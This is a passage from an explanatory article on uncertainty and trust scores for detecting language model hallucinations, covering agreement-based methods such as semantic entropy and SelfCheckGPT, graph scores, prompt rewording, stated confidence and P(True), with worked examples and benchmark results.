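# Uncertainty scores for detecting language model hallucinations, and whether they are more accurate than the model they check

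## What a trust score is and why one is wanted

A trust score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce plausible but false or unsupported statements, called hallucinations. Readers often cannot tell these from correct answers by tone, because the text is equally fluent either way. The trust scores described here are meant to distinguish the two using only the model's own behaviour.

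A trust layer is software that wraps around a base model, the language model that writes the answers, and scores each answer before anyone relies on it. *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports two examples from one such product. Asked which number is opposite 4 on a standard dartboard, the system answered 18, which is next to 4, and gave that answer a score of 0.379. The correct answer is 16. The system gave a score of 0.993 to a correct answer to a sum about hash browns.

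A score has no effect until an operator acts on it. Suppose the operator of a customer service chatbot sets a threshold of 0.5. The hash brown answer goes straight to the customer, while the dartboard answer goes to an employee, or appears on the screen with a warning if no employee is available. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists other ways a system can respond to a low score: decline to answer, check an outside source, or pass the question to a stronger model. A score with a threshold is a detector, because it sorts answers into those that pass and those it flags as probably wrong.

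The choice of threshold matters even in the vendor's own examples. When the product read the operating voltage of an electronic part off a datasheet, one doubtful value scored 0.567. A threshold of 0.5 would let that value through. A threshold of 0.6 would stop it, and would presumably stop some correct answers as well. (Cleanlab, the company that sells the product, picked these examples, so they illustrate the idea and are no evidence of how often it works.)

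### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a raw number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever text it has already written. A standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is called sampling, and each complete answer is a sample. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string of words.

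The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. In a made-up example, a model at a temperature of 1 gives the token "18" a probability of 0.5, "16" a probability of 0.3 and "20" a probability of 0.2. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "18" to about 0.66, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to about 0.42. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so by convention a temperature of zero means always choosing that token.

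So the same question can get different answers from a model that has not changed. Ten samples at a temperature of 1 would contain, on average, five 18s, three 16s and two 20s. Longer answers have more room to diverge, because each token the model draws affects the probabilities of the ones after it. A model that writes out its reasoning first can write a different second line from one sample to the next and end up with a different final number.

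Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, so they are an imperfect guide to whether a claim is true. "16" and "The number opposite 4 is 16" make the same claim, but each wording has its own probability. A popular misconception can also have a high probability.

### Four problems that look alike

People use "hallucination" to mean at least four different things. The simplest is a false statement, such as 18 for the dartboard. Whether a statement is false depends on the world, so no one can settle it by looking at the model.

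A statement can also lack support in a document that the user supplied. If a lawyer asks for a summary of a contract and the summary adds that the supplier's head office is in Toronto, that may well be true, but it is unsupported if the contract never mentions Toronto. Other statements are supported but false, as when a model copies a misprinted voltage from a datasheet. Some are both false and unsupported. Air Canada's chatbot, which Athalye and colleagues cite as a warning, invented a refund policy, and the airline was held responsible for it.

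Instability is a property of a set of samples, so no single answer can show it. An unstable answer may still be correct, as three samples in ten are in the invented example, and a model may also give the same wrong answer every time.

Finally, the question may be ambiguous. Without the word "standard", the dartboard question has more than one answer, because some regional boards, such as the Manchester board, have the numbers in a different order. Samples may then disagree even though each is correct under some reading of the question.

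A score based on repeated samples measures how unstable a model's answers are. The operator mostly cares whether they are false, so the score is useful only to the extent that instability and falsehood occur together. Tests of trust scores tend to simplify the problem. Athalye and colleagues, for example, used only questions with a single correct answer and compared each response with it. This makes for a clean test, but real users also send ambiguous questions, and a detector based on agreement will flag many of them for reasons that have little to do with error.

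### Uncertainty, confidence and where they come from

Wang and Zhang distinguish uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty, $U(x)$, is a score that depends only on the question $x$ and describes how unstable the model's behaviour is on that question. Confidence, $C(x,y)$, also depends on a particular answer $y$ and describes how correct that answer seems.

The ten dartboard samples yield a single uncertainty score for the question, whatever the method, but a separate confidence score for each answer. One simple confidence score is the share of samples that give the answer, which is 0.5 for 18, 0.3 for 16 and 0.2 for 20. A trust layer built on uncertainty alone gives 18 and 16 the same score, so its builder must choose which answer to show by some other means, commonly a separate run at low temperature. High uncertainty usually comes with low confidence in the answer shown, so researchers often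 reverse an uncertainty score and use it as a confidence score. Wang and Zhang do this to compare methods on one scale.

A score of 0.379 can be read as a 38% chance that the answer is right only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 38% of answers with that score are right. An uncalibrated score can still rank right answers above wrong ones.

Uncertainty has two sources. One is ambiguity in the question, called aleatoric uncertainty. Giving the model more knowledge would not remove it, because only the person asking can say what they meant. The other is missing knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, where the question has a definite answer but the model's training did not equip it to produce that answer reliably. Ambiguity can be resolved by asking the user to clarify, while missing knowledge calls for a better-informed model, a reference work or a person.

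Athalye and colleagues argue that two common scores, a model's rating of its own answer and the probability of its tokens, capture only aleatoric uncertainty, and that their product captures both kinds. This division seems too neat, because token probabilities can also reflect missing knowledge. The original dartboard question is clear, so if a model spreads its probability over 18, 16 and 20, missing knowledge must have caused the spread. A harder problem is that ambiguity and missing knowledge can produce the same mixture of samples. A model that has learned the right answer for each of two kinds of board may split its samples between those answers exactly as a model without that knowledge splits its samples between two guesses. Missing knowledge also sometimes produces no spread, for instance when the training text repeated a popular mistake so often that every sample agrees on it.

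### What the score may and may not use

The trust layer scores an answer without consulting any outside source of truth. It does not search the web, look the answer up in a reference database or pass it to a second model trained to check facts. It may send further questions to the base model, draw more samples from it and read token probabilities where the provider supplies them. It may also use an entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies another, because that classifier only compares the answers with each other. These limits apply only to scoring, so the base model can still use a search tool to write the answer that the trust layer scores.

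Wang and Zhang distinguish white-box methods, which use a model's token probabilities or internal states, from black-box methods, which use only its output text. They note that black-box methods are often the only option because many commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide their internal signals.

A trust score is useful despite these limits because there is often no good source to check an answer against, or none that software can search quickly. Where such a source exists, checking against it is better. A fact-checking model needs its own training data and may do badly on questions unlike those it has seen. A score built from the base model's behaviour can be used on any question from the first day, and it can help select the few answers that should get a more demanding check. A trust layer that draws extra samples or sends follow-up questions needs more computation,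 because it has to call the base model several times for each answer.

### How often leading models still guess

A trust layer would have little to do if newer models declined whenever they lacked an answer. Some have come much closer to doing this, and others have not. The best current evidence is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models from different developers, asks each model 3,000 open-answer questions and does not penalize it for declining.

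The firm's "hallucination rate" measures guessing. It is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives mid-November rates of 59% for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis lists much lower rates for Google's models, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

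The trend at OpenAI is hard to read from these numbers because the questions changed in October. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded an improvement from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It then removed questions that had become too easy or had been public, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong, so the later 59% does not show a relapse.

A rate of 59% also does not mean that 59% of the answers are wrong. An operator wants to know what share of the answers a model gives are wrong, which can be estimated from the firm's other figures. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Setting partial answers aside, roughly one in four of the answers it gave was wrong.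 For Gemini 4 Carbon, a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong, or one error in every fourteen answers. Carbon gave no full answer to the remaining 36% or so.

These are hard questions, and error rates in everyday use are probably lower. But the comparison shows why an operator might want a trust score. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon but also many more wrong ones, and an operator would like to keep the 68% that were right and filter out as much as possible of the 22% that were wrong. Switching to a more cautious model also reduces errors, but it gives up some correct answers, and the model may not be available. When Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) came out, Google was supplying Carbon only to selected users. How often a model declines to answer also reflects a single balance that its developer chose for all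 users. With a score, a hospital and a pub quiz app can use the same base model and set different thresholds for accepting an answer.

All of this assumes that the score works, and there is an obvious reason to doubt that. The trust layer has no dartboard or reference book against which to check the base model's answer of 18. It has only more output from the same model. If the model could have produced the right answer, it would presumably have done so the first time, and if it could not, it is unclear how more of its output could show that the first answer was wrong.

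## Scoring an answer by its agreement with other samples

Asking a model the same question several times can show that its answer is wrong without supplying the right one. A model that has learned a fact well gives the same answer nearly every time, while a model that hasn't learned it has to guess, and its guesses tend to differ. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) measured this in *Semantic Uncertainty* by drawing ten answers from a model to each of about 8,000 trivia questions. The ten answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

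An agreement score estimates whether an answer is correct by how well it agrees with the model's other answers to the same question. It can only catch mistakes that vary between samples, not wrong answers that the model gives every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the varying mistakes "confabulations" in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model repeatedly asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

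### The procedure

The trust layer first gets the answer that the user will see, usually at a low temperature. It then sends the model the same question several more times at a higher temperature and uses these samples only for comparison. Wang and Zhang, for example, used a temperature of 0.1 for the answer and 1.0 for five further samples. The trust layer then checks which answers mean the same thing and converts the result into a score.

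Suppose the model answers 18 to the dartboard question, and ten further samples contain six 18s, three 16s and one 20. The share of samples that match the answer is 0.6. Exact matching is good enough for numbers, multiple-choice letters and other answers that a program can put into a standard form. It fails when the model writes sentences, because "It's 18" and "The number opposite 4 is 18" give the same answer in different strings.

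*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free Python package for this kind of scoring from the American health company CVS Health. The package collects an original response and extra ones (five in the paper's example) and returns a score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses how the package compares the responses. The options include exact matching, the probability that the responses do not contradict each other, and semantic entropy, which is probably the best-known agreement score.

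### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. It gives misleading results when applied directly to a model's wordings. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these wordings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers first lowers the entropy to 0.33.

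Semantic entropy is this second calculation, the entropy over meanings:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is a meaning, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of all the wordings with that meaning, given the question $x$.

Kuhn and colleagues group two answers together only if each entails the other, which they test with an entailment model. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so the two sentences go into different groups. A one-way test would have merged the specific claim with the vaguer one. They checked the grouping by labelling 300 answers by hand, and found it accurate 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% of the time on questions about a supplied passage.

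Comparing ten samples with each other requires checking at most 45 pairs, each in both directions. In practice the software checks far fewer, because it compares each new sample with only one member of each existing group. The entailment model is also much smaller than the base model, so this step adds little computation. The shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This holds for meanings, but the entailment model's errors can break it, so the order of the samples can occasionally change the groups.

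Farquhar and colleagues could not get the probability of each wording from GPT-4, which did not expose it at the time, so they used counts instead. If $n_k$ of $M$ samples fall into group $k$, the group's probability is simply $n_k/M$. For the ten dartboard samples, which fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Ten identical answers form a single group with a probability of 1, and since $\ln 1 = 0$, their entropy is 0. Ten different answers give the maximum entropy, $\ln 10$ or about 2.30. To get a score between 0 and 1 where higher is better, an operator can divide the entropy by this maximum and subtract the result from 1. The dartboard question then scores 0.61, though this score is not calibrated.

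Researchers usually judge such a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher trust score than a random wrong one. A coin toss would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score would have an AUROC of 1. Kuhn and colleagues ran the original experiments on OPT, an early family of open models. They obtained 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 from simply counting the distinct meanings.

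Farquhar and colleagues then ran a larger test, with six models and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. They took ten samples per question. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. A version that only counts the answers in each group, without using the model's probabilities, did about as well.

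These models are now old. Wang and Zhang's 2026 comparison used Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are closer to current systems but still well behind the best. The count version of semantic entropy averaged 0.761 in that comparison, with only five samples per question. The questions and grading also differed, so the lower figure does not show that the method has got worse.

### Scoring the answer itself

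Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score, so it gives the answers 18, 16 and 20 the same 0.90. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a method that scores an individual answer by measuring how much the other samples support each of its sentences.

The version that Wang and Zhang tested gives an entailment model one of the samples, $y_i$, and one sentence of the answer, $o_j$, and asks whether the sample contradicts the sentence. It then averages the probability of contradiction over all $M$ samples:

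$$U(o_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(\text{contradiction} \mid y_i, o_j)$$

With a perfect classifier, the dartboard answer 18 would score 0.4, because four of the ten samples contradict it. The answer 16 would score 0.7 and 20 would score 0.9. These are uncertainty scores, so lower is better. The correct answer is 16, but that does not lower its score, because the method only measures how well an answer agrees with the model's other answers.

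Scoring each sentence separately makes the method useful for longer texts. A biography may be right about a person's profession and wrong about their birthplace, and a single score for the whole text would hide this. But a sample that never mentions the birthplace neither supports nor contradicts the sentence about it. The formula leaves out the classifier's "neutral" category and compares only entailment with contradiction, so such a sample still contributes a number, which may mean very little. One sentence can also mix true and false claims, so later methods split sentences further.

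Manakul and colleagues tested this approach on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. It beat the other methods they tried at both the sentence and the passage level. They compared several ways of checking a sentence against a sample, which *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists as word overlap, embedding similarity, question answering, entailment, and prompting a language model to judge the match. Prompting was clearly the best but also required a lot of computation. If the judge checks every sentence against every sample, a ten-sentence answer with ten samples needs a hundred calls, on top of those that produced the samples.

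### Graph scores

Semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Graph scores instead use the entailment model's probabilities. They treat each sample as a point and connect every pair with a line whose weight is the average of the entailment probabilities in both directions.

The simplest graph score uses the degree matrix, which records the total weight of the lines at each point. In the form that Wang and Zhang give, the formula reduces to 1 minus the average weight over all pairs, counting each sample's perfect match with itself:

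$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

If the dartboard samples match perfectly within groups and not at all between them, the weights add up to $36 + 9 + 1 = 46$, and the score is $1 - 46/100 = 0.54$. This is the probability that two samples picked at random (possibly the same one twice) disagree.

Keeping the probabilities helps when answers partly match. Suppose seven samples give a full date, such as 1 October 1998, and three give only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so two-way entailment puts them in separate groups and semantic entropy is 0.61. The degree score would be 0.42 if it also treated the two answers as unrelated. Because entailment holds in one direction, each mixed pair gets a weight of 0.5, which lowers the degree score to 0.21.

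A related score, EigV, is computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the same weights. It acts as a soft count of meanings, and equals the number of groups when the groups are clean. The table shows each method's score for some invented sets of ten samples with clean groups.

| Group sizes | Semantic entropy | Degree score | EigV | Share of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
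| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.1 |

The methods rank the middle rows differently. Semantic entropy and EigV rate an even split between two answers as safer than seven matching samples and three stray ones. The degree score and the share of the most common answer rank them the other way round. That order seems more sensible if the trust layer shows the most common answer, because a few stray samples should not count against it more than an equally common rival does.

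Some evidence favours the graph scores. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 methods on models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, averaging over seven measures of quality. The degree score and EigV ranked highest when the models answered without writing out any reasoning. In Wang and Zhang's tests, the degree score had an average AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.761 for semantic entropy.

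### Why entailment suits facts

Comparing two answers by their embeddings takes less computation than running each pair through a classifier. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts about similar things. The software then computes the cosine similarity of two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

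Two answers can have similar embeddings because they share a topic, even when they contradict each other. "The treaty was signed in 1648" and "The treaty was signed in 1658" share almost every word, so their embeddings will be very close, yet at least one of the sentences is false. An entailment model is trained on examples labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, which encourages it to be sensitive to the one digit that differs. Wang and Zhang make this argument, and they list names, dates, quantities and relations as details that embeddings tend to blur.

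Their results support the argument only weakly. A score based on average embedding similarity reached 0.765, less than two points behind SelfCheckGPT and slightly ahead of semantic entropy, which uses entailment. These are averages over 12 pairings of a model with a set of 500 questions. How a method combines its comparisons seems to matter about as much as how it makes them. The argument is still good for questions whose answers are dates or doses, where a small difference in wording can make the answer wrong.

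Newer methods use the same basic idea. *When can you TRUST Large Language Models?*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, proposes "TRUST scores", which use the similarity in meaning between repeated outputs and need no access to the model's internals. The paper reports that they strongly outperform standard methods, which it describes as relying on single-token outputs or on other assumptions about structure. This is not a comparison with SelfCheckGPT or the degree score, and a large lead over those would be surprising because the agreement scores performed similarly in Wang and Zhang's tests.

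### How many samples, and at what temperature

Comparing an answer with ten samples takes eleven calls to the base model, including the one that produces the answer, and costs about eleven times as much as the answer alone. Running the calls at the same time limits the delay but doesn't reduce the cost. The cost is highest for models that write long reasoning before they answer, because they have to write it again for each sample.

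A small set of samples can all agree even when the model's answers are unstable. Suppose a model answers 18 four times out of five. The probability that five samples are all 18 is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. With ten samples it falls to 11%, and with twenty to about 1%. Using few samples also makes the score coarse. Five samples can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so count-based semantic entropy has just seven possible values, and many answers will get the same score. Ten samples allow about forty values.

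Researchers have generally used small numbers of samples. Farquhar and colleagues used ten for single-sentence answers, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough. Wang and Zhang varied the number with one of the smaller Qwen3 models and found that the AUROC of agreement scores generally rose with more samples. Five seems a reasonable minimum where cost matters and ten a better default, though an operator could also score only the answers where a mistake would be serious.

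If the temperature is near zero, the samples are almost identical whether or not the model knows the answer, and if it is very high, even well-learned facts start to come out wrong. Kuhn and colleagues tried several temperatures on trivia questions and got the best AUROC at 0.5, where earlier work had used 1.0. Their value may not suit other models, because they used OPT models that had only been pretrained, and instruction tuning can change how widely a model spreads its probabilities. Wang and Zhang's good results with recent models all came from a temperature of 1.0.

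The temperature has to stay fixed, because changing it changes the score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. If the invented model gives the answers 18, 16 and 20 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 1.03. It falls to 0.85 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 1.08 at 2. A threshold of 1.0 would therefore flag the question at temperatures of 1 and 2 but not at 0.5.

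### Rewording the question

Repeated sampling explores only some of the ways in which an answer could have come out differently. Ou and colleagues trace the variation to four sources:

- the input, since a small change of wording can change the answer
- the model's parameters, since another plausible training run would have produced a slightly different model
- the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token
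- the decoding process, which picks tokens according to those probabilities

Asking the same question ten times changes neither the input nor the model's parameters. A trust layer around a commercial model cannot change the parameters, but it can easily change the input.

SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the prompt changes. As Wang and Zhang describe it, the method rewrites the question, inserts meaningless tokens or changes the system message (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and may also change the temperature. If the model says 18 when asked which number is opposite 4 on a dartboard, but 16 when asked which number is directly across the board from 4, the first answer depended on the wording, which repeated sampling of the original question might never have revealed.

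A rewording can also change the meaning of a question by mistake, so SPUQ gives less weight to versions that have drifted from the original. With $x_0$ and $y_0$ as the original question and answer, and $s$ as cosine similarity, its score is

$$C(x_0, y_0) = \frac{\sum_i s(x_0, x_i)\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_i s(x_0, x_i)}$$

Suppose three rewordings have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 to the original question, and only the last one leads to a different answer. If a matching answer counts as 1 and a different one as 0, the similarity-weighted score is $1.8/2.2$, or 0.82. A plain average would be 0.67.

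Rewording has had mixed results. In Wang and Zhang's tests, SPUQ used the original question plus four rewordings and averaged 0.776, a little below the best agreement scores. It beat them all with GPT-5-mini on trivia (0.786, against 0.724 for SelfCheckGPT). But with a small Qwen3 model on questions about a passage, it scored only 0.705, against 0.778 for the degree score. SPUQ compares answers by their embeddings, so it has the same problem with dates, although a builder could use an entailment model for the comparison instead. Producing the rewordings normally takes at least one extra model call. On this evidence, rewording is worth trying where a model's samples agree suspiciously often, but it is not a better default.

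### Where the comparison goes wrong

Many false alarms come from the comparison step. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. Two-way entailment put the two dates in separate groups, so the method flagged the answer as a probable confabulation, although the dates were consistent and the reference answer gave only the year. Entropy over wordings, the cruder method, classified the answer correctly.

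Extra detail in general causes the same problem. If one sample adds a reason or qualification that another omits, the shorter sample no longer entails the longer one, even though both give the same answer. Wang and Zhang suspect that some methods got weaker results on GPT-5-mini for a similar reason, since its samples may vary more in wording while meaning the same thing. A builder can reduce the problem by asking for short answers, or by extracting the final answer from each sample before comparing them.

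An entailment model that sees only two answers, without the question, may treat a very short answer as different from a full sentence that means the same thing. "Paris" is not a statement, so it cannot entail "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues solve this by attaching the question to each answer before comparing them. This step is easy to forget when building a trust layer from parts, and leaving it out would penalize a model for giving short answers.

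Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is correct, if the question has several right answers. Asked to name a moon of Jupiter, a model might say Europa four times, Io three times, Ganymede twice and Callisto once. All ten answers are correct, but their semantic entropy is 1.28, well above the 0.90 for the dartboard question, which the model got wrong. Ou and colleagues point out that creative and conversational prompts can also have many valid answers. A score that counts only contradictions should do better, since "Io is a moon of Jupiter" does not contradict "Europa is a moon of Jupiter", provided the entailment model classifies the two answers as compatible. Otherwise the operator needs to exclude such questions from agreement scoring or rewrite them so that only one answer is right.

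The score's accuracy also depends on the type of task. With a Qwen3 model that wrote out its reasoning, Ou and colleagues found that the degree score had an AUROC of 0.88 on trivia and 0.87 on school mathematics, but only 0.45 on Python programming problems. There were just 164 programming problems, so 0.45 is not clearly different from chance, but it is too low for the score to be useful as a detector. This is probably because the entailment model was trained on ordinary sentences, whereas two programs can look completely different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and do different things. Running both programs on the same inputs would be a much better test of whether they agree.

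## Scoring an answer by self-evaluation and token probabilities

Agreement scores need several extra answers to every question, which takes a lot of computation when the answers are long. A trust layer can use much less computation by asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct (self-evaluation), or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to its own words as it wrote them.

### Asking for a percentage

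The simplest prompt asks for the answer and a confidence together: "Which number is opposite 4 on a standard dartboard? Give your answer and the chance, from 0% to 100%, that it is right." A typical reply would be "18, 90%", which gives a trust score of 0.90. The trust layer can also ask for the percentage in a second message, after the model has answered.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested both versions on the chat models of the time. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct answers. On trivia questions, GPT-4's error was 0.024 when it stated its confidence as a percentage, and 0.078 when the score was the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the error of the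 stated percentages rose to 0.350.

Later models also judge their own answers to hard questions poorly. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on difficult multiple-choice questions, many of them medical. The model got 72% right, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.263. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 98%. Its stated confidence was also not much good for ranking answers, with an AUROC of only 0.648.

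*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the confidence percentages models state mostly fall between 80% and 100% and are mostly multiples of 5. That leaves about five common values, so moving a threshold from 91% to 94% changes almost nothing, while moving it just past 95% can flag a large share of the answers at once. The clustering is worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

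*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) mentions one possible cause, which is that models imitate the way people express confidence. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that models contain better information than their stated ratings convey. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a representation of confidence forms while the model is writing its answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and that it contains more information than the token probabilities do.

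In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that inflate a model's stated confidence. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and traced which components had been pushing the stated confidence up. A small set of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, caused most of the inflation. Adjusting them cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111. Giving every answer the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would bring this error close to zero, so the improvement doesn't show that the adjusted percentages are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The adjustment also requires access to the model's weights.

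Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is the right choice when the provider returns only text, there is no budget for extra calls, and a strong model is answering questions it mostly knows. The typical failure is a wrong answer with a stated confidence as high as 95%. Sometimes the model gives no usable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), rewording the prompt left Mistral-7B giving almost no readable confidence on three of five question sets. A trust layer should treat a missing number as missing, not as zero.

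### Asking for a verdict

A trust layer can instead ask for a verdict: "Someone answered 18 to this question. Is that correct, incorrect, or are you not sure?" It can then score "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0. Averaging the scores from two differently worded prompts gives a slightly finer score.

Some models express uncertainty more readily in words than in numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. On the 300 puzzles whose clues did not settle the answer, the model still answered with certainty 14% of the time when it could choose between words such as "is" and "might", 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. These results come from one small model with its reasoning mode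 switched off, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other models.

The prompt above attributes the answer to "someone" because models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models the same answers in two ways, as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message. On average, confidence was higher for the "own" replies by 18 percentage points when the models stated a percentage, and by 27 points when they chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration with no extra work. It may help less with ranking answers, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

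Verdicts suit a system that only needs to sort answers into a few groups, such as "send", "warn" and "escalate". When they fail, it is typically because the model rates nearly every answer "correct". An operator then can't pick out the worst 10% of answers to review, because there are only three possible scores. A longer scale of phrases helps a little. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range.

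### The probability of "True"

The trust layer can get a much finer score by reading the probability of the verdict and not just the word. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as P(True). The prompt gives the question and the proposed answer, 18, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The model might reply "(A)", having given "A" a probability of 0.62 and "B" 0.31. The score is then $0.62/(0.62+0.31)$, or 0.67.

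Kadavath and colleagues tested self-evaluation on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. When the largest model scored one of its answers above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 0.5 and calibration was poor. Adding twenty solved examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones.

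They also found that P(True) works better if the prompt first lists several of the model's own samples. For the dartboard question, the prompt would list 18, 16, 18, 20 and 18 as possible answers and then ask whether 18 is true. This clearly helped with short answers, but helped less with code and long solutions to maths problems. It also requires the extra computation of sampling several answers, which P(True) otherwise avoids.

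The evidence conflicts on whether P(True) is better calibrated than a stated percentage. Tian and colleagues found it worse for ChatGPT on trivia, with a calibration error of 0.164 against 0.068 for the stated percentage, but they had to estimate P(True) from repeated replies because they could not read the probability directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it better for all six of their chat models, with average errors of about 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for the stated percentage. Those errors are large partly because each model had to rate all four options of every multiple-choice question, three of which were wrong. A trust layer scores only the answer the model chose, so its errors would normally be smaller. P(True) seems the better default where token probabilities are available.

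Self-evaluation typically fails by accepting any plausible answer. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested it on trivia questions with Qwen3-8B. So many answers scored close to 1 that no threshold could pass an acceptable share of the right ones without also passing 24% of the wrong ones.

### Listing the rivals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this failure to what they call suggestibility. If a model has little information about a person, simply including a claim in the prompt can raise the model's confidence in it. In their example, a model gives 60% to each of the claims "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980" and "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1990". Either number looks reasonable alone, but the claims contradict each other, so they can't both be 60% likely.

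Their correction divides the confidence in the answer $y_0$ by the total confidence in the answer and its rivals:

$$C_{\text{norm}}(y_0) = \frac{C(y_0)}{\max\left(1, \sum_i C(y_i)\right)}$$

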